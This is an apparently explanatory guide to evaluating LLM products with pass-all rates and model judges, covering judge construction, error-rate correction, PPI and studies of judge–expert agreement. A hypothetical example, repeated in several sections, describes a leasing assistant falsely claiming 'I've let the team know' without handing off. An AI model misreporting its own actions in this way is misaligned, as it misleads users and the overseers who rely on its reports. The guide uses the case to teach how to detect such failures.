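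The guide prefers a "pass all" rate, the share of examples that pass every check. The rate is easy to interpret, and a team can break it down by check to see what is causing the failures. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* recommends the same rule for combining evaluators.

In the table, the pass-all rate could be anywhere from 20% to 50% for the old version and from 20% to 70% for the new one, depending on how many failures fall in the same traces. Adding checks can also lower the rate even if the product hasn't changed. Ten independent checks that each pass 95% of traces give a pass-all rate of about 60%, and an eleventh would lower it further. If each of the ten wrongly fails 2% of good traces, about 18% of good traces will fail at least one check.

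Anthropic has a different objection to pass-all rates and recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately, but a pass-all rate counts both as failures. This matters most early on, when few traces pass every check and a team needs to see whether it is making progress.

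A good compromise, which the hamel.dev guide also suggests, is to separate the failures serious enough to stop a release from those the team can tolerate, and to calculate a pass-all rate for each group. If only the date check blocks a release, the assistant's score rises from 50% to 90%, and formatting failures count toward the other rate.

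## Building a model judge from expert labels and checking it

Code can check whether a tour is in the calendar, but not whether the AI leasing assistant should have passed a renter to a human. Missed handoffs were among the three largest failure categories at Nurture Boss. A leasing agent can recognise a missed handoff when she reads the conversation, but the signs vary too much for a fixed rule. A model judge may be able to detect them too, if its developers give it her criteria and then measure how often its verdicts match hers.

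### One failure and about 150 labels

The hamel.dev guide recommends building a judge only for failures that persist after the team has fixed its prompt, because each judge needs at least 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance. Even for those failures, a crude code check may be enough. Husain and Shankar publish instructions for coding agents on building evals. The set on writing judge prompts (Kortix hosts a copy) describes an AI interviewing coach that should ask about specific past events. A search for words like "usually" and "typical" could catch overly general questions quite well, even though the task seems to need a model.

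Each judge should look for a single kind of failure. The hamel.dev guide says the most common mistake is asking one judge to catch too many kinds of error. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* calls such a judge a "God Evaluator" and says its author has never seen one work well.

The expert then labels 100 to 200 traces pass or fail for this failure alone, so a trace with a wrong date but a proper handoff is a pass. Between 10% and 20% of the labelled traces supply examples for the judge's prompt. Another 40–45% form the development set, on which the team compares the judge's verdicts with the expert's while revising the prompt. The rest form the test set, which the team leaves untouched until the prompt is final. The guide recommends 30 to 50 failures and 30 to 50 passes in each of these two sets. Each set therefore needs at least 60 traces, so 100 labels are too few, and the expert has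 to label about 135 even if each set gets 45% of them.

Failures are hard to collect when they are rare. If 2% of conversations contain a missed handoff, the expert would have to read about 3,000 random traces to find 60. She will have to search for likely cases instead, such as conversations where a renter typed "speak to someone". But failures that are easy to search for may also be easy for the judge to detect, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

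*Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* suggests running requests through a smaller, weaker model and labelling its mistakes. Asking a strong model to invent defects works less well, in the author's experience, because they come out too exaggerated or too subtle. A weaker model's mistakes seem fine for the development set, but they may still be cruder than the product's own, so the test set should come from real traffic as far as possible.

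### A short judge prompt

A first version for the leasing assistant might read:

```
You check conversations between renters and an apartment
leasing assistant for one failure: a missed handoff.

FAIL if the assistant carried on alone or dropped the matter after any of these:
- the renter asked for a person
- the renter reported something urgent, such as a leak
- the assistant had no flat that met the renter's request

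PASS otherwise, including when the assistant offered a handoff.
Ignore wrong dates, tone and formatting.

Example: A renter wanted a one-bedroom flat with a study.
The assistant said there were none and ended the chat.
Critique: The renter was still looking. A leasing agent
could have suggested a small two-bedroom flat.
Verdict: FAIL

[two or three more examples, including passes]

Conversation and transfer log: {trace}

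Write a short critique, then PASS or FAIL.
```

The critique in the example matters because it contains expert knowledge that the rules leave out. Husain writes in his field guide on hamel.dev that adding expert critiques to the prompt often raises agreement with the expert by 15–20%, though he doesn't give the data. In his 2024 guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, he blames most bad judge prompts on their examples. Developers leave out the critiques or make them too terse, choose examples that are all alike, or omit information that the expert had when she decided.

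### Three rounds at Honeycomb

The guide's main case is Honeycomb's query assistant, which turns a request in plain English into a database query. Phillip Carter was the domain expert. The judge's prompt described the query language, gave guidelines and included three example queries with critiques. In one example, the user asked for a count "per hour" and the assistant produced a query covering a single hour. The query ran, but it was marked as a failure in the critique because someone who asks for hourly counts needs at least ten hours of data to see a pattern.

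Husain sent Carter a spreadsheet with each request, the query, and the judge's critique and verdict. Carter filled in his own version, and Husain used the differences to revise the judge's prompt by hand. After three rounds, the judge's verdicts matched Carter's on more than 90% of the queries. About half the queries were failures, so 90% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8.

This is a good result for so little work, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Husain reports agreement without separate rates for failures and good queries, and doesn't mention a held-out test set. Carter could also see the judge's reasoning, which alerted him to his own inconsistency, so agreement may have risen partly because he moved towards the judge. A team can rule this out by having its expert label the traces before seeing any of the judge's verdicts.

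### Why accuracy misleads

Raw agreement is a poor measure of a judge when failures are rare, as it is with two human reviewers. If 2% of conversations contain a missed handoff, a judge that passes everything is right 98% of the time. Real judges can come close to passing everything. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes an experiment in which 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty computer programs. The models recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but under 25% of the incorrect feedback.

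The team therefore needs two rates:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good outputs that the judge passes.

"Positive" here means that a failure is present. Many papers, and *Validate Evaluator*, Husain and Shankar's instructions for checking a judge, use the word for a correct output, so readers have to swap the two rates when they compare numbers with those sources.

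Suppose the handoff judge has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 95%, and 2% of 1,000 conversations contain a missed handoff.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed handoff | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No missed handoff | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | **67** | **933** | **1,000** |

The judge catches 18 of the 20 failures but raises 49 false alarms, so only 27% of the cases it flags are real failures. Its accuracy is 94.9%, lower than that of the judge that passes everything. It flags 6.7% of cases, more than three times the true failure rate.

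Whether this is good enough depends on how the team uses the flags. They work very well as a reading list, because the leasing agent can read the 67 flagged conversations in about half an hour and find 18 failures, while 67 random ones would probably contain one or two. If each flag automatically interrupted the conversation and called a human, nearly three out of four interruptions would be mistaken.

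### Revising without fooling yourself

*Validate Evaluator* aims for both rates above 90% on the development set and accepts 80% as a minimum. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* considers such requirements too strict, because human reviewers rarely meet them and can miss half the defects when tired. These positions can be reconciled, since a judge that catches 75% of failures may well do better than a tired reviewer, and the team can use it as long as it knows the figure is 75%.

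To improve the judge, somebody has to read the traces where it disagrees with the expert. If the judge passed a conversation that the expert failed, the definition of a failure may be too loose. If it failed one that she passed, the prompt may need an exception, for instance when the renter declines an offer to talk to a human. Sometimes the expert has to relabel a trace because the label is wrong or her standard has shifted since she wrote it (criteria drift). If both rates are low, *Validate Evaluator* suggests using a more capable model. If they stop improving before they reach the target, it suggests splitting the failure into narrower ones.

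Software can also rewrite the judge's prompt. GEPA, a prompt-tuning algorithm, tries changes and measures whether they improve agreement with the human labels. In 2024 Husain wrote that he hadn't had much luck with such optimizers, and adjusted his prompts by hand. The current hamel.dev guide allows them once people have inspected some of the disagreements between the judge and the human labels themselves. Rewording the prompt won't help if the judge fails because it wasn't given the transfer log, or because a tenth of the labels are wrong. If the optimizer maximises accuracy on data with few failures, it may produce a judge that passes everything, so the average of TPR and TNR is a safer target.

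Tuning makes overfitting likely, even if no development example appears in the prompt. Say a team tries 20 prompts that all have a true TPR of 80%, and scores each on 40 failures. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 91% by luck. Versions of one prompt share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller in practice, but an optimizer may run hundreds or thousands of evaluations.

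The team keeps a separate test set and runs the judge on it once to check for overfitting. If the result is much worse than on the development set, the judge may have overfitted, though small samples and differences between the sets can also produce a gap. The team can then revise the judge, but it needs newly labeled traces for the next final test. It is tempting to reuse the old test set instead, because it is already labeled and the expert is busy.

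### What the judge sees and which model runs it

The hamel.dev guide advises giving a judge little more of the trace than it needs to decide, since extra material can make its verdicts worse. For example, a judge that checks booking dates needs the renter's message, the date she wrote it and the booking request, but not the pet policy or forty earlier messages about parking.

The guide's test for a doubtful item is to remove it and compare the verdicts with the human labels again. If agreement holds or improves, the team can probably leave it out. With 40 failures, though, one changed verdict moves the TPR by 2.5 points, so reading the traces whose verdicts changed is more informative than comparing the totals. If a trace is too long for the judge's context window, the team can give the judge a search tool, which adds cost and delay.

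The guide considers it usually fine to use the same model for the application and the judge, because the judge has a different and much narrower task, and what matters is its TPR and TNR on held-out labels. Teams often worry about this, and research has found that models can be biased when they evaluate their own outputs. I expect trouble mainly where both uses depend on the same skill. For example, a model that calculates two weeks from 2 June as 9 June may make the same mistake when it checks the booking. The team will catch this in testing only if the test set contains such bookings.

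The measured rates apply only to the model version and prompt that were tested. *Validate Evaluator* tells teams to pin the exact version, because providers update models without notice, and to repeat the check after any change.

### Correcting the failure rate

A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct the count. Let π be the true failure rate and f the share of traces that the judge flags. The flags consist of failures it caught and good outputs it wrongly flagged:

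f = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for π gives:

π = (f + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

If the handoff judge flags 12% of this month's conversations, the estimated failure rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. For this judge, the uncorrected share is too high when fewer than a third of conversations fail and too low when more do.

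The correction assumes that the expert's labels are right and that the judge makes errors on this month's traffic at the same rates as on the test set. The test set doesn't need the same share of failures as the traffic, so it can be half failures. But if those failures are unusually obvious, the measured TPR will be too high and the corrected failure rate too low.

The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad outputs equally often. When J is close to 0, dividing by it greatly magnifies small errors in the rates. The formula can also give a negative estimate. If the judge flags 4% of traces and its TNR is 95%, the estimate is −1.2%, because false alarms alone would be expected to flag about 5% of traces if every trace were good. Software usually reports a negative estimate as zero, which a manager could easily mistake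 for evidence that there are no failures.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The two rates come from small samples. If the test set contains 40 failures and the judge catches 36, the measured TPR is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%. If the judge passes 38 of 40 good outputs, the interval for its TNR is about 83% to 99%.

Lee and colleagues carry this uncertainty into the final estimate. In the notation used here, with n traces from traffic, m₁ labelled failures and m₀ labelled good outputs, the variance is approximately:

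[f(1 − f)/n + π² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

The handoff judge flagged 120 of 1,000 traces and was tested on 40 failures and 40 good outputs. With those numbers, the adjusted interval runs from 0% to about 15%, so an estimate of 8.2% is much less precise than it sounds.

Roughly 90% of the variance comes from the TNR, because most traffic is good and a small change in the false-alarm rate therefore changes the count a lot. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot batch first and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between failures and good outputs. Here it would be worth labelling many more good outputs, since having 400 instead of 40 would shrink the margin to about 3.4 points either way.

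But the 400 good outputs and 40 failures took 440 labels, and if the expert had instead labelled 440 random traces and counted the failures, her margin of error would have been about 2.6 points without a judge. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone for the same labelling effort. The judge's advantage is greatest when about half of outputs fail, and even then a judge with equal TPR and TNR needs both above roughly 85%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

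So to estimate a single month's failure rate, the team might as well count the expert's verdicts. The judge becomes useful if its error rates stay stable, because the team can then run it on next month's 10,000 conversations without labelling hundreds more.

How a team calculates the interval also matters. *Validate Evaluator* and *judgy*, a free Python library, use the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the labelled examples at random and measures how much the result varies. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items because they were often badly calibrated in simulations. This could happen with a judge that passes all 40 good outputs in the test set. Every redrawn sample will also show a TNR of 100%, but by the rule of three, the judge's false-alarm rate could still be about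 7%.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's failure rate using a random sample of the traffic that both the expert and the judge have scored. The team subtracts the judge's failure rate on this sample from the expert's, then adds the difference to the judge's rate on all the traffic.

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 conversations for missed handoffs. The leasing agent reads 200 of them chosen at random and finds 17 missed handoffs, or 8.5%. The judge flagged 25 of the same 200, or 12.5%, including 15 of the 17 she found. It therefore overcounts by about 4 points, and the PPI estimate of the rate across all 10,000 is 12 − 4 = 8%.

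A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = expert's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The software chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, here about 0.6, so the estimate is 8.5 + 0.6 × (12 − 12.5) = 8.2%. The expert's labels alone would have a margin of about 3.9 points. Ordinary PPI reduces it to 3.4 and PPI++ to 2.8, the same margin as nearly twice as many human labels would give. The improvement is worth having because the judge's verdicts cost very little, but the team still has to keep labelling.

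The gain from PPI++ depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's. In this example ρ² is about 0.49, and the variance falls by almost 49%. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The accompanying software, evalstats, does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that PPI has lower variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction in large samples. But Lee and colleagues show that PPI is biased when the labelled sample has a different failure rate from the traffic. The judge's own test set is therefore unsuitable. Half its examples are failures, so the expert's failure rate is 50% and the judge's is about 47.5%. PPI would add the 2.5-point difference to the estimate, raising it from 12% to 14.5%,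 when the true figure is about 8%.

A team with a balanced test set should therefore use Rogan and Gladen's formula, and one with a random sample should use PPI++. Standard PPI also doesn't apply if an agent chooses each trace to label based on earlier labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI assumes a sampling scheme fixed in advance, though some recent extensions drop that assumption.

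### Comparing two versions of the product

Teams mostly want to know whether a change helped, and a judge can badly mislead them about this. Suppose a new version of the leasing assistant starts writing "I've let the team know" without transferring anyone. If the judge is given only the messages, it will pass many of these conversations. Say 10% of conversations contain a missed handoff in both versions, but the judge's TPR falls from 90% on the old version to 50% on the new one, while its false positive rate stays at 5%. The flagged share drops from 13.5% to 9.5%. Correcting both with the old error rates gives 10% and 5.3%, so the team would conclude that the failure rate had nearly halved when it hadn't changed.

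Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, demonstrates the problem by comparing two models on biology questions from a benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan and Gladen's correction, with error rates measured on one model and applied to both, put it 33 points behind, and the 95% interval excluded zero. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, against 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead at about 15 points.

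Biology was one of the worst cases, and a product team's judge should have a much higher J than 0.09. But on maths questions, where the judges were better and the two models were practically tied, the raw verdicts still showed a difference of about 4 points that looked statistically reliable. The PPI++ estimate correctly showed no clear difference.

Arawjo describes a scenario in which a model judge reached "substantial agreement" with human raters but still produced a highly significant result that was false. This happened even though the researchers had averaged several judges, kept a held-out set and used two human raters. Arawjo advises never running a significance test on raw judge scores.

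Teams can address this by labelling some outputs from each version. For the leasing assistant, the agent could read 100 random conversations from the old version and 100 from the new one, without knowing which is which. The team could then compare the judge's error rates before trusting the measured difference between the versions. With only a handful of failures in each hundred, the agent would notice a collapse like the one in the example but not a modest decline. Fiedler also wants teams to report the judge's error rates for each version, with intervals, and to make a weaker claim when those rates are poor or differ, rather than search for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

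## How closely model judges agree with experts

Suppose the handoff judge gives the same verdict as the leasing agent on 85% of traces. That is a good result if a second leasing agent would agree with her on 80%, but a poor one if the second agent would agree on 97%. Published studies give a team some idea of how much agreement to expect from a judge, but many tested models that are now two or three years old, and the headline figures often leave out how well the experts agreed with each other.

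### What the studies found

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues, who coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge", compared GPT-4's judgments of chatbot replies with people's. The two agreed more than 80% of the time, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026). Many later studies built on this result, but it comes from an early model and general questions in English, whereas judging a discharge summary or a legal opinion takes professional knowledge.

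Medicine has the largest body of evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. In the 13 studies compared on raw agreement, judges matched human experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. In the ten studies that reported Cohen's kappa, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. Another set of 13 studies reported correlations between the judge's scores and the experts', which ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The table shows some of the individual results.

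| Task | Judge (year of release) | Match with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines | Four models together, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 (2024–25) | 96% |
| Rating discharge summaries and patient-education dialogues | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 80%, kappa 0.59 |
| Matching biomedical terms to standard concepts | GPT-5.2 (2025) | 66% |
| Rating the quality of medical images | GPT-4o (2024) | kappa 0.88 |
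| Validating medical concepts | Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | kappa 0.78, but 0.24 for altered concepts |
| Rating the safety of counselling replies | GPT-4o (2024) | correlation 0.48 |

The kind of question seems to matter more than the age of the model. GPT-4o matched experts very well on image quality and poorly on counselling, while GPT-5.2, released over a year later, had the lowest raw agreement in the review, at 66%. Its task had four possible answers, though, so that figure is further above chance than it would be for pass or fail. Judges tend to agree with experts most on narrow factual questions. Chung and colleagues split hospital summaries into 13,290 statements and found 89% agreement on whether they were factual. Agreement on mental-health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective, was 73%.

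Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people on ordinary medical concepts, but agreement fell sharply when researchers altered those concepts. A good average can hide this kind of failure, so a leasing team whose judge does well on typical traces should also test it on odd ones, such as one in which a renter asks to speak to a person and then changes her mind.

The medians are probably somewhat too high. Only a minority of the 134 studies supplied these figures, and researchers whose judge agreed poorly with experts had a good reason to revise it before publishing. GPT-4o was the most common judge, used in 34 of the studies, so the review mostly covers an older generation of models.

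A small study in law shows how badly a model judge can fail. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on a case, and the official examining committee marked it out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

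| Script written by | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o's marks average about 63 points more than the committee's, but subtracting that difference would not correct them. The scripts would be left with 25, 27 and 22, so the disastrous one would still look nearly as good as the others. The largest gap was on the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every script 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every script 28.

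The study used only three scripts, one judge and one prompt, which asked for eight different scores at once. A team that followed the advice on building judges would have tested GPT-4o on marked scripts from earlier years and found the problem before relying on it. The committee members at first thought the judgments looked legally sound, and changed their minds only after reading them closely.

### How well would a second expert do?

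Experts make mistakes and disagree with each other, so even an excellent model judge won't always agree with them. Suppose each expert gives the right pass/fail verdict 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A judge that agrees with one of these experts on 82% of traces therefore matches that expert as often as another expert would. A judge that never made a mistake would agree with the expert on only 90% of traces, because the expert is wrong on the rest.

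Many studies compare the judge with the majority vote of several experts, which can make the judge look better than a single expert when the two are equally accurate. For example, if a judge and three experts each label traces pass or fail with 90% accuracy and make errors independently, the experts' majority vote is right 97% of the time. The judge agrees with that majority on 88% of traces, while two experts agree with each other on 82%, so comparing these figures gives the judge an apparent six-point advantage.

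The choice of standard can change the result even more. Li and colleagues report that Chen, Wen and Zulkernine's judge of medical summaries agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Requiring agreement with only one expert is very generous because, with pass/fail verdicts, every item on which the experts split counts as a success, whatever the judge's verdict.

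These calculations don't hold if the judge and the experts make the same mistakes. If the judge and both leasing agents believe the assistant when it writes "I've let the team know", they will agree perfectly, but wrongly, about conversations in which nobody was told.

### A test for replacing a reviewer

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with a colleague into a statistical test. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 labelled examples, and it goes through the people one at a time:

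1. Set one person's labels aside.
2. On each example, count how many of the remaining people agree with the judge and how many agree with the person set aside. The one with more support gets a point, and if they tie, both do.
3. Work out the share of examples on which the judge gets a point, ρⱼ, and the share on which the person does, ρₚ.
4. Test whether ρⱼ is significantly greater than ρₚ − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. The researchers use 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

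After a correction for running several tests at once, the judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

Suppose a leasing agent and two colleagues label 100 traces, and the agent and the judge are each compared with the two colleagues. They agree with the colleagues equally well on 84 traces, the agent does better on 10, and the judge does better on 6. Counting ties for both, the agent scores 94% and the judge 90%, a gap of 4 points with a standard error of about 4 points. The judge easily passes if the test allows a gap (ε) of 20 points, but fails at 10 because the standard error is too large to rule out a gap that size. A judge can therefore pass while doing worse than the expert, if it is close enough given its lower price. A team whose product gives drug doses should probably choose a smaller ε than the one recommended for experts.

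The basic version is also unreliable when failures are rare. If all three reviewers flag the same 5 traces out of 100 and the judge marks every trace as a pass, each reviewer ties with the judge on 95 traces and does better on 5. That 5-point gap is small enough that the judge passes the test without catching a single failure. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels. A product team could also run the test on a set with roughly equal numbers of failures and passes, and should check the judge's true positive rate either way.

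Their own results are now mainly of historical interest, because the strongest judges were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some kind of prompt. Success depended heavily on what the judge assessed. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support for queer teenagers, all six passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine qualities, often ones that needed more emotional intelligence or context. With a plain prompt, none passed on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations that Zheng and colleagues had introduced. Its expert labellers agreed with each other only 66% of the time, and such disagreement makes the test harder to pass.

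### Judges from 2026

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a revised test with much newer judges. It doesn't require the same people to label every example. For each example, the software draws three human labels and replaces one with the judge's. It then compares the panel's agreement before and after, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa that works for more than two raters. It repeats this on hundreds of random resamples. The judge passes if disagreement grows by less than a tenth in at least 95% of the resamples. For instance, if the human labels start with an alpha of 0.60, the judge can lower it to about 0.56 and still pass.

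Because alpha corrects for chance, this version would reject the judge in the example above, which passes everything. But the permitted loss grows as human agreement falls, and in simulations a judge giving random answers could pass the test when human agreement was below 0.1. The researchers therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

The study tested 18 judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 35% of the 201 judge-dataset combinations with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 47% with whichever prompt worked best for each judge. The 47% is somewhat optimistic because each judge had several attempts at the same examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Gemma 3 12B, a small model that anyone can download, also passed on 8 of 17, so a newer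 and larger model isn't always a better judge.

Models can evidently do poorly on a task even when people agree closely on it. Every text judge passed at identifying sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. On that dataset, agreement among people had an alpha of 0.90, which fell to 0.61 when the best judge replaced one of them.

Most of these datasets involve general tasks such as spotting irony, rating prompts or choosing between pictures, so they are only indirect evidence of how closely model judges agree with lawyers or clinicians. The test worked well on one dataset that has correct answers, in which people sorted small photographs into ten categories with 94% accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

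About 100 examples are often enough for the test. At 30 seconds a trace, three reviewers could each label 100 traces in 50 minutes. That is two and a half hours of staff time in total, which is little work for a product with thousands of users. A team with only one qualified reviewer can't run the test in this form, but Calderon and colleagues describe a variant that compares a judge with a single expert.

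### Why judges and experts disagree

Missing context is the easiest cause to fix, but it requires supplying the context, because a stronger model won't help a judge that isn't given the transfer log. Medical researchers seem to underuse this fix, since only 6 of the 134 studies in the healthcare review had their judge look things up in sources such as clinical guidelines or patient records.

Missing knowledge is harder to deal with, because a developer can put only some of what experts draw on into a prompt. In a study covered by the same review, Dai and colleagues found that model judges checking diagnosis codes confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled past illnesses. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), a case study in dietetics and mental health, points out that experts in such fields combine analysis with intuition,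 pattern recognition and practical experience.

Newer models probably have more medical and legal knowledge, and a reference answer can supply some of what they lack, but only if the judge uses it. GPT-4o was given the correct legal analysis and still gave the Polish scripts 28 out of 30. Other research has found judges ignoring the reference and relying on their own knowledge. To check for a missed pet policy, a team could have the judge quote the relevant sentence of the policy before giving its verdict, which makes it easier to see whether the judge used it.

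Rubrics and examples do more to reduce leniency. Saggar and colleagues built an automatic examiner for medical students that marked generously until they told it to be stricter. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, adding four labelled examples to the prompt improved nearly all the judges. On a set of rated summaries where every judge had failed with a plain prompt, two passed with the examples. The researchers think the examples brought the judges' scores closer to the human range. Asking the models to reason step by step made results worse in 45% of cases.

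Judges may also reward length and polish. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer replies regardless of quality. Vasilev and colleagues found that judges of clinical summaries were bad at noticing repetition and invented facts, and in some cases followed experts' scores less closely than BERTScore did. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed that adding an apology to unsafe text could lead a safety judge to classify it as harmless. A leasing assistant often apologises, so a judge that looks for missed handoffs should have to find the transfer in the log, which gives tone less chance to affect the verdict.

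Models also tend to favour text in their own style or from their own family. Much of the research on this bias involves choosing between replies, so the bias may matter less for a single pass/fail question. A team can check for it by running a judge from a different company on the same labelled traces. Another option is to combine models from several companies. Such combinations had some of the highest agreement in the healthcare review, but their tasks were also well defined, so it is hard to tell how much combining the models helped.

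Some disagreement comes from judges contradicting themselves. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had models score replies from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the scores conflicted with the comparisons in 23% of pairs. This is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers counted it as a conflict when the judge gave two replies the same score but preferred one of them, which a person might easily do too. Using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, cut the rate to 15%. In some cases the judge also preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, or called replies equal and then ranked them. A team that only asks the judge for a pass or fail on one type of failure avoids both kinds of contradiction.

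Better models have helped least with languages that have little training data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that Fu and Liu tested judges in 25 languages and found an average kappa of about 0.3 for consistency. Consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, most of all in these languages. Researchers often don't check for this. Of the 33 papers in the survey, eight never compared their judge with human or reference labels, and some others did so only in English. If a landlord's tenants write in Somali as well as English, the leasing team needs a Somali speaker to label some of the judge's test set.

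### The validity objection

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers adopted model judges before finding out what the scores mean. They borrow two terms from the social sciences. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure. They then challenge four assumptions behind the use of judges.

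A correlation between a model judge's scores and human scores is hard to interpret when the criteria behind them are unclear. People take such correlations as evidence that a judge can stand in for human judgment, but Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the human scores are often a poor standard, since researchers define their criteria inconsistently or not at all. In SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries, annotators scored "fluency" from 1 to 5 according to the quality of individual sentences. One later paper on model judges wrote its own definition of fluency and used a scale of 1 to 3, while another gave no definition.

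This is a strong objection to published averages, including the medians from healthcare. It applies less to a leasing team with one written definition of a missed handoff and one person who decides hard cases. But that definition could still be wrong. If renters care most about how long they wait for a human, a model judge could agree with the leasing agent on every trace and still miss what matters to renters.

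Research suggests that model judges often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and mix up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Minor changes to a text can reverse a verdict. A product team can check how capable its judge is by measuring the true positive and true negative rates on its own traces. The judge's explanations are a bigger concern, because a critique can sound convincing without reflecting what led to the verdict, and few researchers have checked whether critiques do. A developer who edits the prompt in response to a critique may be fixing something that played no part in the error.

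Chehbouni and colleagues also question the seemingly unlimited scale of model judges. They worry that developers use related models to generate training data, guide training and score the result, so that scores rise without any real improvement. A leasing team can create the same problem in a smaller way by rewriting the assistant's prompt until the judge's scores go up, which is one more reason for the leasing agent to label new conversations after each rewrite.

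The critics concede that judges are generally cheaper than people. They compare the enthusiasm for judges to the early enthusiasm for Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where data quality later declined. They also worry about lost income for crowd workers, the energy that models use and the social biases that judges may spread. These concerns are reasonable, but a team with 10,000 conversations a month would need about 83 hours to read them all at 30 seconds each, so without a judge it would realistically leave most of them unchecked.

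One advantage of model judges is that they can be more consistent than people. With the standard prompt, judges passed Omar and colleagues' test 71 times, and in 49 of those cases the panel agreed more after a judge replaced one of the people. Higher agreement may be a drawback on subjective matters such as hate speech, because disagreement between people can be informative. For such cases, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test that also fails a judge that raises agreement too much.

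A model judge can be consistent and still be wrong. GPT-4o gave three worthless pieces of legal analysis the same score, 28 out of 30. If a reviewer makes random errors, many of those errors cancel out when a team averages a large number of verdicts. But a judge that always accepts the claim "I've let the team know" will be wrong every time the claim is false, and running it on another 10,000 conversations won't reduce that error.

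## Letting models find the failures

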